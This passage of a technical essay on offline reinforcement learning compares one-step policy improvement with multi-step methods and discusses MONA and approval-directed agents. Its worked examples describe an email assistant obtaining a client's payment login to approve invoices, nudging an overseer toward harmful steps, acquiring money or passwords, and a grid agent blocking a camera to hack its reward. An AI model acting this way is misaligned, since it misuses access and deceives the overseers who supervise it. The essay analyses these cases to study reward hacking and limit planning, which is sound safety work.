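The guidance weight w sets the strength. At w = 0 the system is a behavior clone, at w = 1 it imitates the good actions, and above 1 it extrapolates beyond them. The corrections correspond to slopes of log-probabilities, and adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities. Ideally, then, the system samples from

π_w(a|s) ∝ β(a|s) · f(A(s, a))ʷ

where ∝ means "proportional to" and f says how strongly the label favors an action with a given advantage. If f is the exponential function, w is the same as h. Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, write the same policy as a mix, β^(1−w) · π₊ʷ, where π₊ is the policy that imitates good actions.

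Suppose π₊ is the exponentially weighted policy at h = 0.1, which promises overnight delivery with probability 0.026. Setting w to 5 gives the policy for h = 0.5 without retraining, and the probability rises to 0.56. An operator can lower w just as quickly if the assistant misbehaves. But safety tests at one value of w are poor evidence about another, and anyone who controls w can raise it beyond what the developers tested.

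With a yes-or-no label, the function f is either 0 or 1. Raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so in theory changing w should have no effect as long as it stays above zero, and the overnight promise would stay at 0.033. Frans and colleagues acknowledge this but found that changing w still affected performance, presumably because the trained network departs from the ideal. This makes the effect harder to predict from the formula.

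They also prove that a policy of this form is at least as good as the human policy whenever f is bounded, never negative and never decreases as the advantage rises. The proof compares two independent draws from the human policy, a and b. The action with the higher score also has at least as high a weight, so

[Q^β(s, a) − Q^β(s, b)] · [f(A(s, a)) − f(A(s, b))] ≥ 0

When we average over both draws, the average of score times weight is at least the average score times the average weight. Dividing by the average weight, we find that the new policy's average score is at least V^β(s), which is the condition in the policy improvement theorem. The result also covers filtered imitation and exponential weighting, but it assumes exact advantages and exact sampling.

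In some experiments, Frans and colleagues used a goal as the label and had no critic. They compared w = 3 with w = 1 on 24 simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. With the higher w, success rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% on a task of moving a cube using camera images, but fell from 46% to 41% in a maze with teleporters. Performance sometimes declined at high w, which they think happens because the policy moves too far from the data. *ReGuide* (2026) applied guidance to diffusion policies trained on expert demonstrations.

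### How much the size of a score matters

The same human record and scores can produce anything from a slight change to a complete one. The last column of the table shows the result if the critic scores the overnight promise 100 instead of 10.

| Rule | Usual timetable | Early finish | Overnight promise | Overnight promise, if scored 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
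| Exponential, h = 0.1 | 0.668 | 0.306 | 0.026 | 0.995 |
| Filtered imitation | 0 | 0.967 | 0.033 | 1 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.028 | 0.876 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| Random from top tenth | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Exponential, h = 0.5 | 0.263 | 0.180 | 0.557 | over 0.999 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Best-of-N and choosing from the top fraction depend only on the order of the scores, so exaggerating a score that is already the highest has no effect. Exponential weighting depends on the size of the gaps, so the exaggerated score makes even the mildest setting in the table almost greedy. Filtering is also affected, because the higher score raises the average to 1.29 and an early finish no longer passes. If a critic's rankings are more reliable than its magnitudes, this is a reason to prefer a rule that uses only rankings. However, such a rule ignores the size of the gap even when a rare action really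 is a hundred times better.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the sensitivity. One gives each sampled action a weight according to its rank. The other keeps exponential weights but fixes a limit on the KL divergence instead of fixing h. An optimization routine then finds the h that meets the limit, so if every score becomes ten times larger, h becomes ten times smaller and the policy stays the same. Their algorithm measures the divergence from the latest policy, but a developer could measure it from the human policy instead. They also limit how far the network can move when it learns the new weights, because limiting the weights alone doesn't control what the network does with actions outside the sample. Both limits apply to an average over many situations, so the policy can still change drastically in a few of them.

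## When a single step is enough: evidence from fixed datasets

Stopping after one improvement step gave up all of the possible gain in the three-state example, where the policy stayed stuck in state 1, but very little of it in backgammon. Until 2021, most work on offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed record and cannot practice, was based on the assumption that further steps were worth taking. Brandfonbrener and colleagues challenged that assumption by stopping after one step.

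The experiments used D4RL, a collection of recorded behavior, mostly of simulated robots learning to run, hop or walk. A score of 0 corresponds to acting at random and 100 to an expert controller. The "medium" recordings come from a partly trained controller, the "medium-expert" recordings add an expert's runs, and the "random" recordings come from a controller that acts at random. The table gives average scores over ten training runs with different random seeds. The methods in the last three columns use the same code and the same KL penalty for leaving the demonstrator's behavior.

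| Recording | Copying | One step | Five rounds | Continual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker, medium | 70.2 | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 49.8 | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 60.1 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 93.6 | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 48.1 | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
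| Halfcheetah, random | 2.2 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Walker, random | 0.7 | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 2.6 | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

On the medium hopper data, one step of policy improvement scored 33.5 points higher than copying, while five rounds scored 3.2 points higher. Five rounds did better than one step on the random halfcheetah and hopper data, but no method learned to move well from those recordings.

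Brandfonbrener and colleagues also compared three one-step rules with the best published scores of multi-step methods, and at least one of the three won on 10 of 16 datasets. This comparison is less reliable because, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out, some of the published scores came from an older version of the recordings, which generally gives lower scores. On nine locomotion datasets with matching versions, they report totals of 684.6 for one step and 698.5 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a multi-step method that lowers the critic's scores for actions missing from the record. Kang and colleagues re-implemented eight methods in one framework and found a similar gap on the same nine datasets, with 675.6 for one step and 690.2 for IQL. On these tasks, one-step methods therefore seem to score about 2% lower than well-tuned multi-step methods, but higher than multi-step methods that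 lack the refinements of those methods.

### Why later rounds went wrong

The continually updated policies often improved for a while and then collapsed. A stronger penalty for departing from the demonstrator's behavior could prevent the collapse, but it also brought all three methods to about the same score. The size of each step matters as well as the number of steps. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) found in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that chains of smaller steps could tolerate a wider range of total strengths.

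Brandfonbrener and colleagues identify two causes of the collapse. The first is *distribution shift*, the growing difference between the recorded behavior and the new policy's behavior. To measure it, they saved policies at many points during training on the medium halfcheetah data, trained a fresh critic for each one on a separate set of recordings, and compared its estimates with results in the simulator. The critics' errors tended to increase with the policy's KL divergence from the demonstrator. New recordings of the same demonstrator would not solve this problem, because they would still contain little information about the new policy's actions.

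The other cause is *iterative error exploitation*, in which each round of improvement seeks out the critic's overestimates and the next round of evaluation spreads them to earlier decisions. Suppose the critic makes an error ε in judging each situation and action, and that this error depends on the record but not on the policy. Then:

estimated Q^π(s, a) = true Q^π(s, a) + E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

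The errors add up as rewards do, so training maximizes them too. When a policy moves toward overrated situations, it encounters more of these errors, which raise its estimated value, and training then shifts it further in that direction. Under the human policy the errors stay small, because the demonstrator mostly visits situations that the dataset covers well.

The two causes produce different errors. On the halfcheetah data, the critic used in training increasingly overestimated the policy's value. Critics trained independently for the same policies also became less accurate, but without the same upward bias. Reusing the data and the old critic therefore added an upward bias to the errors caused by distribution shift.

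A 15-by-15 grid shows the mechanism. The top right square always gives a reward of 1, while the 29 squares along the left and bottom walls give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The demonstrator follows the best policy with probability 0.2 and otherwise moves at random. The dataset contains 100 of its paths, each 100 moves long. The learner knows how every move works and has to estimate only the rewards.

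If the record contains four rewards from a wall square, their average has a standard deviation of 0.5, so there is a 16% chance that it is above zero and the bad square looks attractive. Suppose the average reward for one such square appears to be 0.5. In the first round, the critic estimates values under the demonstrator's behavior, which soon leads away from the square, so the error adds little to the value of going there. Once the policy has learned to stay nearby, the next evaluation can include the false 0.5 at every move. With γ at 0.9, the estimated value of staying can reach 5, when the true value is −5. In the run that Brandfonbrener and colleagues illustrate, the policy after one step had the highest true value, and further rounds made it worse.

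They then changed only the demonstrator, replacing the best policy in the mixture with one that always heads down and left. This demonstrator visits the noisy walls much more often, so the learner estimates their rewards accurately. It also reaches the good square less often, so the human value function only weakly indicates where that square is. Several rounds now did far better than one. Mixing random and medium halfcheetah recordings produced a similar switch, and it took surprisingly little medium data for one step to outperform several.

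The translator resembles the first demonstrator more than the second. A competent person rarely sends disastrous emails, so the record contains little information about how bad they are. An assistant that plans several rounds ahead is more likely to find a disastrous email that the critic has wrongly scored as excellent.

### When one step reaches the best policy

One step can beat several because it avoids errors, but this doesn't explain why it should come close to the best possible policy. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021) gives conditions under which one step reaches the optimum exactly. Its method, *behavior value estimation*, trains a critic to estimate only the demonstrator's value function. When the system runs, it takes the single greedy step of choosing the action the critic scores highest.

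Their main result concerns tasks that end in success or failure, with no other rewards and no discounting. Actions must have predictable effects, and every attempt must end eventually. The demonstrator must also have some chance, however small, of succeeding from every situation where success is possible. Under these conditions, one greedy step on the exact human value function gives an optimal policy.

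The proof works one action at a time. If success is still possible, at least one action has a higher value than certain failure, so the greedy policy chooses such an action. Since the action's effect is predictable, success must still be possible in the next situation. The same reasoning applies to each later action, and because the attempt must end, it ends in success. The demonstrator can be very unreliable, as long as the critic can distinguish a tiny chance of success from none.

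The argument that a single step is enough fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the translator can answer an inquiry with a short quote, which wins the job half the time, or a detailed proposal, which wins it 90% of the time if someone follows up properly. The translator usually forgets to follow up, so proposals win only 30% of the time. One step of policy improvement would choose the short quote, even though the assistant could have learned to send the follow-ups.

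The loss can still be small when the conditions fail. In a grid that Gulcehre and colleagues built as a counterexample, a random policy had a value of −9.518 from the starting square. One step of policy improvement raised that to 42.160, and the best possible policy reached 42.359, so the single step achieved 99.6% of the possible gain.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) checked how often a single step of improvement is enough in ordinary benchmarks. They listed every state of 155 deterministic games and puzzles, some with tens of millions of states, and calculated the exact value function of a policy that acts at random. In 104 of them, always taking the action with the highest value under that function was optimal. The tasks were short or shortened, lasting 10 to 200 moves, and using exact values excluded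 the errors a learned critic could make. Still, the result suggests that planning beyond the first step adds little in many benchmarks, which makes them a lenient test of one-step improvement.

With learned critics, the amount of data matters. Gulcehre and colleagues compared their one-step method, behavior value estimation, on recorded Atari games with a form of Q-learning, a multi-step method that scores each action as if the best-scored actions will follow it. The two had similar median scores on the full recordings. On small subsets, behavior value estimation did considerably better, and Q-learning severely overestimated its own returns. The version that outperformed all the other methods in their main Atari comparison also included a penalty that ranks recorded actions from successful games above other actions. That penalty produced the largest improvement, so the result is only partly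 evidence for taking one step.

### Joining pieces of different recordings

Mazes provide the strongest evidence against stopping. In D4RL's Ant Maze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal, and the recordings for the medium and large mazes contain few or no good routes from start to finish. The learner has to join part of one recorded path to part of another, which researchers call *stitching*. Kostrikov and colleagues report these success rates, in percent:

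| Maze and recording | One step | IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.3 | 87.5 |
| Small, diverse | 60.7 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 0.3 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 47.5 |

The totals are 125.3 for one step and 378.0 for IQL. Kang and colleagues found nearly the same totals, 115.2 and 384.0, in their own framework. Kostrikov and colleagues argue that one-step methods looked better on the running and hopping tasks because the recordings of those tasks already include many near-optimal runs.

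The human value function can in principle join paths, since it counts every continuation the demonstrator might take, but it gives little weight to the right one. Suppose a route has ten junctions and the demonstrator takes the correct exit at each with probability one third. Ignoring other routes and discounting, the demonstrator's chance of reaching the goal from the start is about 1 in 59,000. An exact critic could still use the small difference in value between exits to choose the correct one, but a learned critic's errors would easily hide it. The signal doesn't shrink this way in a multi-step method, which values each exit on the assumption that the improved policy will also choose well at later junctions.

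Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a small U-shaped maze with one good recorded path and 99 random ones. The reward for entering the goal is 10, and a quarter of all moves send the agent somewhere random. The one-step values shrink so quickly with distance from the goal that noise dominates them, and the resulting policy is poor. IQL's values stay close to the optimal ones. In Ant Maze, IQL also improved as its setting τ moved away from 0.5, the value at which its critic learns the human value function. This is good evidence that the critic's planning, and not some other feature of IQL, caused the improvement.

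Taking more steps doesn't guarantee a better score, though. Kang and colleagues tested improved versions of CRR and CQL in Ant Maze, and they scored 41.9 and 89.0, both below the one-step method. Kang and colleagues could not reproduce CQL's published total of 303.6.

More recent experiments also complicate the conclusion about mazes. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained several methods on up to a billion recorded actions per task, a thousand times the usual amount. These included contrastive RL (CRL), a one-step method that learns which later situations tend to follow an action in the record. In a giant maze that a simulated humanoid walks through, CRL performed much better by the end of training than the standard multi-step methods, including IQL. Every standard method failed completely on the hardest task, moving eight cubes.

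Park and colleagues attribute much of this to how critics learn. Most critics, including some used for one-step improvement, learn partly from their own estimates for the next situation, so errors accumulate over a long task. CRL does not. In a test where the learner had to memorize a sequence of 256 to 4,096 correct actions, a critic whose updates spanned 64 actions handled longer sequences better than one whose updates spanned a single action. The method that scaled best overall, SHARSA, combines behavior cloning with a critic of the recorded behavior, and shortens the task by choosing intermediate goals. A critic of the demonstrator's behavior can therefore be enough for long tasks if it scores large choices, such as intermediate goals.

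*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also reports mixed results. In a large maze navigated by a simple moving point instead of a robot, CRL reached the goal in 33% of attempts, IQL in 34%, and IVL, a related multi-step method, in 48%. IQL did well on two of the five goals but never reached the other three, while CRL had some success on all five. Extra steps can help a great deal with stitching, but only if the critic stays accurate over the whole route.

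### A many-step method with a one-step result

The number of rounds can also be a misleading guide to how far an algorithm plans. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, study methods like CQL that repeatedly re-evaluate the current policy but penalize the critic for giving high scores to actions the policy takes more often than the demonstrator. They prove that, for one version of this penalty with a coefficient of exactly 1, the critic settles at

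Q_penalized(s, a) = Q^β(s, a) · β(a|s) / π(a|s)

Although the algorithm evaluates the new policy π in every round, the result contains the *human* value function. The penalty cancels the effect of planning with the improved policy. In their version, the policy maximizes the average logarithm of this score, which equals the average of log Q^β(s, a) minus the KL divergence from the human policy. That is the trade-off behind exponential weighting, with log Q^β as the score and h = 1, so the solution is

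π(a|s) = β(a|s) · Q^β(s, a) / V^β(s)

In the late-delivery complaint from the first section, the probability of apologizing rises from 0.6 to 0.71, that of waiting falls from 0.3 to 0.12, and that of offering a discount rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Putting these probabilities back into the penalized critic gives every reply the same score, 5.1, so running more rounds of the algorithm doesn't change them.

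The proof requires positive rewards, a finite set of situations and actions, exact calculations and an unusual loss for the critic. When Eysenbach and colleagues met these conditions in small grids, the two methods produced almost identical policies. Standard CQL does not meet them, but on most of 100 random grids it still agreed with one-step RL much more often than chance. The agreement was closest at a moderate penalty, since a very strong penalty makes CQL behave more like plain imitation. The two can still differ greatly in practice, as CQL's higher published scores in Ant Maze suggest.

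Eysenbach and colleagues also tested whether each critic could predict its own policy's returns. The one-step critic, Q^β, underestimated them on all four D4RL datasets they used, while CQL's critic overestimated them on two, despite being designed to underestimate. We would expect Q^β to underestimate the measured reward when the improvement works, because it is calculated as if the less skilled demonstrator will make all the later decisions.

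### From simulated robots to people

Most of these recordings come from trained controllers or scripts, and few come from people. They can show how an algorithm performs with narrow data, long tasks and an inaccurate critic, since those problems don't depend on who produced the recordings. They are weaker evidence of whether human recordings have the features that made one step succeed.

Results on the few human datasets are mixed. D4RL includes recordings of people controlling a simulated robot hand that turns a pen. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, plain copying scored 79.6 on this task, one step 72.4 and IQL 75.0, so both improvement methods did slightly worse than copying. In the three kitchen tasks, where people operated a simulated arm to move objects such as a kettle, one step had the highest total, 181.7, compared with 150.4 for copying and 153.4 for IQL. These four tasks are too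 few to support a general claim about human data.

Gulcehre and colleagues tried to simulate human demonstrations by making a skilled agent act at random a quarter of the time. Copying worked best on the agent's clean data but did worse on the noisy data. Their one-step method with the ranking penalty scored as well on the noisy data as copying did on the clean data. But human mistakes are often habits. A learner can see from random errors what happens after many different actions, but if a translator always quotes too low, there is no record of what a higher quote would have earned.

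A human record may also combine several people with different skills and methods. The closest match in Kang and colleagues' tests is a set of recordings covering an agent's whole learning process, from incompetence to skill. On these tasks, the one-step method scored a total of 2,038 and IQL scored 3,077. For an assistant trained on a whole office's email, Q^β would similarly value each plan as if an average member of the office handled every later message, so it would undervalue plans that only the best members could complete.

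People also act on information missing from the record. If the translator offers discounts mainly after angry phone calls, a critic trained only on the emails may wrongly predict that discounts drive clients away. The simulated controllers mostly chose their actions from the same measurements that the learner receives, so these benchmarks barely test this problem.

Finally, Brandfonbrener and colleagues chose each method's penalty by testing six settings in the simulator, where a fall does no harm. The developer of an email assistant would have to test the settings on real clients or guess. One step has a practical advantage here, because its scores depended much less on the penalty than the multi-step methods' scores did.

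## Long-run consequences inside the human's value function

One-step improvement might seem short-sighted, but because Q^β counts later rewards, it can favor a single action whose payoff is distant.

For example, an agency offers the translator its client database for a fee of 2. The database earns nothing that day, but the translator would use it to win extra work worth 0.2, on average, at each of the next 50 decisions. With γ at 0.99, those gains total 7.8, so buying the database has a Q^β value 5.8 higher than declining. Under myopic optimization, which counts only the immediate reward, buying would score 2 lower than declining.

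The same reasoning applies to resources that people might not want an AI system to collect, such as money, passwords or authority over other people's work. If the demonstrator would use a resource in ways that earn reward, one-step improvement favors acquiring it, even if the demonstrator rarely acquires it. One-step improvement still gives little credit to plans like the five-email scheme, because the demonstrator probably wouldn't carry out the later steps.

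### A two-decision example

A translator's client emails a billing question. The assistant can answer it ("work"), which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, or ask for a login to the client's payment system ("set up"), which earns nothing immediately. With the login, it can either give up the access without using it ("restore"), for a reward of 0, or approve the translator's invoices ("exploit"), which earns 10 because the reward counts money received.

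If the translator would exploit the login with probability p, and there is no discounting, the opening choices have these values:

Q^β(start, work) = 1

Q^β(start, set up) = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p

A greedy improvement step therefore sets up only if p is above 0.1. At p = 0.01, setting up is worth 0.1, so the assistant answers the question instead. But the same step also changes what the assistant does once it has a login. Exploiting then scores 10 and restoring scores 0, so the assistant will misuse a login that a client sends unasked, even though it won't ask for one.

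A gentler improvement rule can also leave some chance of setting up, so the full plan can become more likely even though the step gives it no credit. Suppose the translator sets up 5% of the time, and the step uses exponential weighting with h = 1. The probability of setting up falls to 2.1%, but the probability of exploiting afterwards rises from 1% to 99.6%. The probability of the full sequence therefore rises from 0.05% to 2.1%, about 42 times what it was.

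One-step improvement can miss good plans for the same reason, as it did with the detailed proposals that the translator usually forgot to follow up on.

This limit on planning comes from using the translator's average returns as scores. A method that maximizes total reward over both decisions, minus the same KL penalty, would assign setting up a value of log(0.99 + 0.01e¹⁰), or about 5.4, because it accounts for improvement in the later choice too. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that returns from an existing policy estimate the value of continuing with that policy, and in general can't replace the optimized value.

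### Which later steps count

The probability p describes what people do after setting up, so a plan can get full credit even if people rarely start it. If the translator asks for a login once in 200 cases but always exploits it, p is 1 and setting up is worth 10. A greedy step would raise the probability of the whole plan from 0.5% to 100%. This pattern may be common in real records, since people often take an unusual first step because they intend to take the next one.

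A learned critic also has to estimate p, often from very few cases. If p is 0.01 and there are five recorded logins, there is a 5% chance that the record includes at least one exploit. In that case, the critic would estimate p to be at least 0.2, and setting up would appear to be worth at least 2.

People may also complete a harmful plan without understanding it. In *MONA*, which proposes a training method that limits planning, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) discuss scoring an AI's action by having a human overseer finish the task. They argue that this prevents reward hacks the overseer is very unlikely to complete, but not hacks the overseer might complete unknowingly. The AI has an incentive to nudge the overseer toward the next step, and similar nudging appeared in their experiment where a frozen model finished the task. In the payment example, the assistant might request the login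 through a form that also approves the invoices by default. If this raised p from 0.01 to 0.2, setting up would become the better choice.

### When the human does not take over

In use, the improved assistant usually makes the later decisions itself. For a policy π, the resulting error in the score is

Q^π(s, a) − Q^β(s, a) = γE[V^π(s′) − V^β(s′)]

where s′ is the next situation. If the assistant will earn more than the translator from there, Q^β is too low. In the payment example, it scores setting up at 0.1 when the greedy assistant would go on to earn 10. If the assistant will do worse than the translator, Q^β is too high.

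The mismatch is small when the policy has barely changed. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite a guarantee for this case, which takes the average advantage in the situations the demonstrator visits and subtracts a penalty for the probability moved between actions. The penalty is so large that, with γ at 0.9, the guarantee ensures no gain once the policy has moved more than about 6% of its probability in every situation. Most of the improvement steps in earlier sections moved much more, so their success depended on the task.

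### Learning from an expert's cost-to-go

Researchers in imitation learning encountered the same mismatch. They often use costs instead of rewards, and define the expert's *cost-to-go* as the expected cost of letting the expert finish the task. This is the human value function with the sign reversed.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, use the expert's value function in an algorithm called AggreVaTe. They wanted to fix a weakness in methods that train a learner only to agree with an expert. When the learner is driving a car near a cliff, these methods treat every disagreement as equally bad. The learner might even learn to drive straight off the cliff, because an expert in a falling car keeps going straight and is easy to imitate.

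AggreVaTe begins by observing the expert. In later rounds, the learner drives until a random moment, tries one action, and hands control to the expert, who finishes the drive. The algorithm records the cost that follows, adds it to the data from earlier rounds, and trains the learner to choose actions with low expected cost. Because the expert always finishes the drive, the recorded costs never reflect the learner's own later choices, even after many rounds. AggreVaTe therefore corresponds to a single improvement step, re-estimated each round in the situations the learner reaches.

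Ross and Bagnell prove that, with enough rounds and data and a suitable training method,

learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + Tε

Here T is the number of decisions, and ε is how far the best policy available to the learner falls short of choosing the action with the lowest cost-to-go, averaged over the situations met in training. The possible loss grows only in proportion to T. Ross and Bagnell note that supervised copying without interaction cannot guarantee this. If the learner can represent the best choice everywhere, ε is zero and the learner does at least as well as the expert.

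They also describe how the method can fail when ε is large. Suppose a driver can reach a goal by a short, narrow road between cliffs or by a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road well, so its cost-to-go there is low, and AggreVaTe sends the learner that way. But the learner can't steer as precisely and eventually falls, although it could have managed the safe road. The policy improvement theorem doesn't rule this out, because no policy available to the learner matches the expert on the narrow road. An email assistant might likewise agree to a delicate price negotiation because the translator negotiates well, and then handle it badly.

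### Letting the learner finish some attempts

*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) studies what happens when the expert, which it calls the reference policy, is poor. It proves that if the reference always finishes the trajectory, training can appear to succeed completely while the learner misses an arbitrarily large gain from changing one decision. The proof uses a small example, much like the payment one, in which one opening action looks slightly worse than the other if the reference finishes but is far better if the learner makes the next decision.

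After each trial action, their algorithm, LOLS, picks either the reference or the learner at random to complete the task. Chang and colleagues prove an upper bound on a weighted sum of the learner's extra loss compared with the reference and its extra loss compared with the best changes to single decisions. When training goes well, the learner therefore either roughly matches the reference and has little to gain from any single change, or does substantially better than the reference.

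This was tested on a program that builds a sentence's grammatical structure one action at a time. The table gives the percentage of words attached to the correct parent word when the learner chose the actions leading up to each trial. The suboptimal reference chooses the right action when it is obvious and an arbitrary action otherwise.

| Reference policy | Reference finishes | Each finishes half | Learner finishes |
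|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Always arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Scoring actions by the reference's continuation works very well when the reference is good, but with an arbitrary reference it does 13.6 points worse than sharing the work between the reference and the learned policy. The benefit of sharing varies by task. In Chang and colleagues' part-of-speech tagging experiment with an optimal reference, accuracy was 95.6% when the reference finished and 94.1% when the two shared the work. In classifying network intrusions, the choice made almost no difference, even with a bad reference.

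Sharing also weakens the limit on planning. If an assistant that already exploits logins finished only a tenth of the attempts, and the translator finished the rest with p at 0.01, setting up would be worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.09, enough to make it the better opening choice. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models by running a version of AggreVaTe for a chosen number of iterations and then switching to reinforcement learning. The limit disappears after the switch.

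### Setting the length of the added planning

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, control the amount of planning directly. Their method, THOR, has the learner maximize its rewards over k steps plus the demonstrator's estimated value at the end. Written with rewards instead of their costs, the objective is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV^β(sₖ)

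At k = 1, this is the objective of AggreVaTe and of a greedy improvement step. Without a limit on k, it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. At k = 2, the assistant in the payment example would assume that it, rather than the translator, will exploit the login, so setting up would be worth the full 10 even if the translator would never exploit it.

The effect of k is more gradual in longer plans. Suppose the payoff of 10 requires four more steps after setting up, the translator would take each with probability one half, and abandoning the plan earns nothing. At k = 1, setting up is worth 0.625, less than the reward of 1 for working. Each extra step of planning removes one factor of one half, which doubles the value of setting up. That value reaches 1.25 at k = 2, which is enough to change the choice, and 10 at k = 5.

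Sun and colleagues prove how the possible loss depends on k and on ε, the gap between the value estimates and the values of the best possible policy. This gap includes both the demonstrator's lack of skill and the critic's mistakes. In a task they construct, the policy for k = 1 falls short of the best by an amount proportional to γε/(1 − γ). For larger k, the shortfall is at most proportional to γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ). With γ at 0.9, and leaving out constant factors, these expressions give 9ε at k = 1, 1.4ε at k = 5 and 0.5ε at k = 10.

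The task for k = 1 has a row of states with no penalty and a row with a penalty of 1 per move. The value estimates are off by just over one half, enough to make the penalized row look slightly better. A one-step planner moves there and stays, because its score doesn't include the penalty for the state it is about to enter. A two-step planner includes that penalty directly.

"Best" in these results means best for the measured reward. A longer horizon helps the learner find good plans beyond the demonstrator's ability, but it also brings the learner closer to a reward hack if the hack earns the most reward.

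In experiments on simulated control tasks, THOR often needed long horizons. Sun and colleagues trained an expert, estimated its value function from recordings, and gave the learner only that estimate. On four tasks with continuous actions, including hopping and swimming, the learner needed a horizon k of about 20% to 30% of the task's length to perform well, and with k = 1 it learned very little. But k = 1 did well on average in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

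These results are consistent with the success of one-step methods on fixed datasets, because those methods start from a copy of the demonstrator. THOR's learners started without a copy and could reach situations that the recordings barely covered, where the value estimates were poor. The experiments therefore show that the demonstrator's value estimate alone is often a poor guide, but they don't show that improving a good copy requires long plans.

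A developer can also limit the situations in which an AI plans, instead of how far ahead it plans. In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) consider a planner that optimizes freely within a chosen set of situations and uses the old policy's value whenever it leaves the set. They prove that the resulting plan is worth at least as much as one greedy action followed by the old policy, and at most as much as the best policy that differs from the old one only in the chosen situations. An email assistant could make long plans for arranging meetings, while scoring access to a payment system by what the translator would do with it.

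Farquhar and colleagues tested how planning length affects reward hacking in a small grid. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole for a reward of 1, and a camera ends the task when it detects the box going in. The agent can earn more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. Each move reduces the reward by 0.01. They varied the length of the planning horizon and scored what happens after it using the value function they had computed for a policy that behaves as intended.

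With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. Blocking the camera doesn't help the one-step agent because the policy used to compute its values would never take advantage of the blocked camera, just as it would never take advantage of setting up when p is zero. The grid was small enough for exact planning, so errors from training a large model didn't affect this result.

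Farquhar and colleagues then added random errors to the value function. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, because a short one relied too heavily on the faulty values. Even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for the agent to discover the hack. The researchers could identify those horizons because they knew what the hack was. A developer who doesn't know which hacks are possible couldn't identify them this way.

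## Scoring actions by an overseer's judgement instead of measured outcomes

A critic doesn't account for anything the reward leaves out, so in the payment example it scores exploiting the login highly even if nobody had a right to approve the invoices. A developer could instead ask an overseer to read each proposed action and predict how useful it will be, before anyone sees the results. The overseer would probably give a very low score to approving the translator's invoices with the client's login, however much money it would bring in.

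### Approval-directed agents

In 2014, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed scoring actions by an overseer's judgement, under the name *approval-directed agents*. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent, by contrast, takes the action with the best predicted results, including results the overseer could not foresee. Farquhar and colleagues describe their training method, MONA, as having a similar aim to approval-directed agents.

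In chess, a goal-directed program plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed program plays the move its overseer would think best. The approval-directed program misses brilliant moves that the overseer wouldn't understand, but the overseer's mistakes are likely to do less damage. If a bored overseer skims an assistant's proposed emails and rates them carelessly, the assistant will send some mediocre emails, but it has no reason to hide them unless the overseer would approve of hiding them. An assistant with a badly specified goal may have such a reason, because an overseer who noticed the problem would interfere.

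The timing of the overseer's judgement also matters. Suppose the assistant could persuade the translator, over several weeks, that using clients' logins is normal, and the translator might then rate the practice highly. An assistant that maximizes its future ratings would gain from this plan, but one that follows the translator's present judgement would reject it if the translator would object to it today.

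The ratings have to reflect the stakes as well as which action is best. Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to forward a file to a subcontractor, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that the file is confidential. The overseer knows whether it is. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, forwarding has an expected rating of 0.99 and asking first has 0.01, so the assistant forwards the file. If the overseer instead rates forwarding 1 when the file is harmless and −500 when it is confidential, forwarding's expected rating falls to −4.01, and the better choice is asking first, which is rated 0.

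### How MONA works

Approval alone doesn't limit planning. If ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the approvals over a whole task, an early action gets credit for its effect on later approvals, even if that effect is to mislead the overseer. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes this credit. In each situation, it looks for the action that maximizes

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

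Here r is the immediate reward, and the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning replaces the approval with γE[V^π(s′)], the discounted reward the AI itself is expected to receive later.

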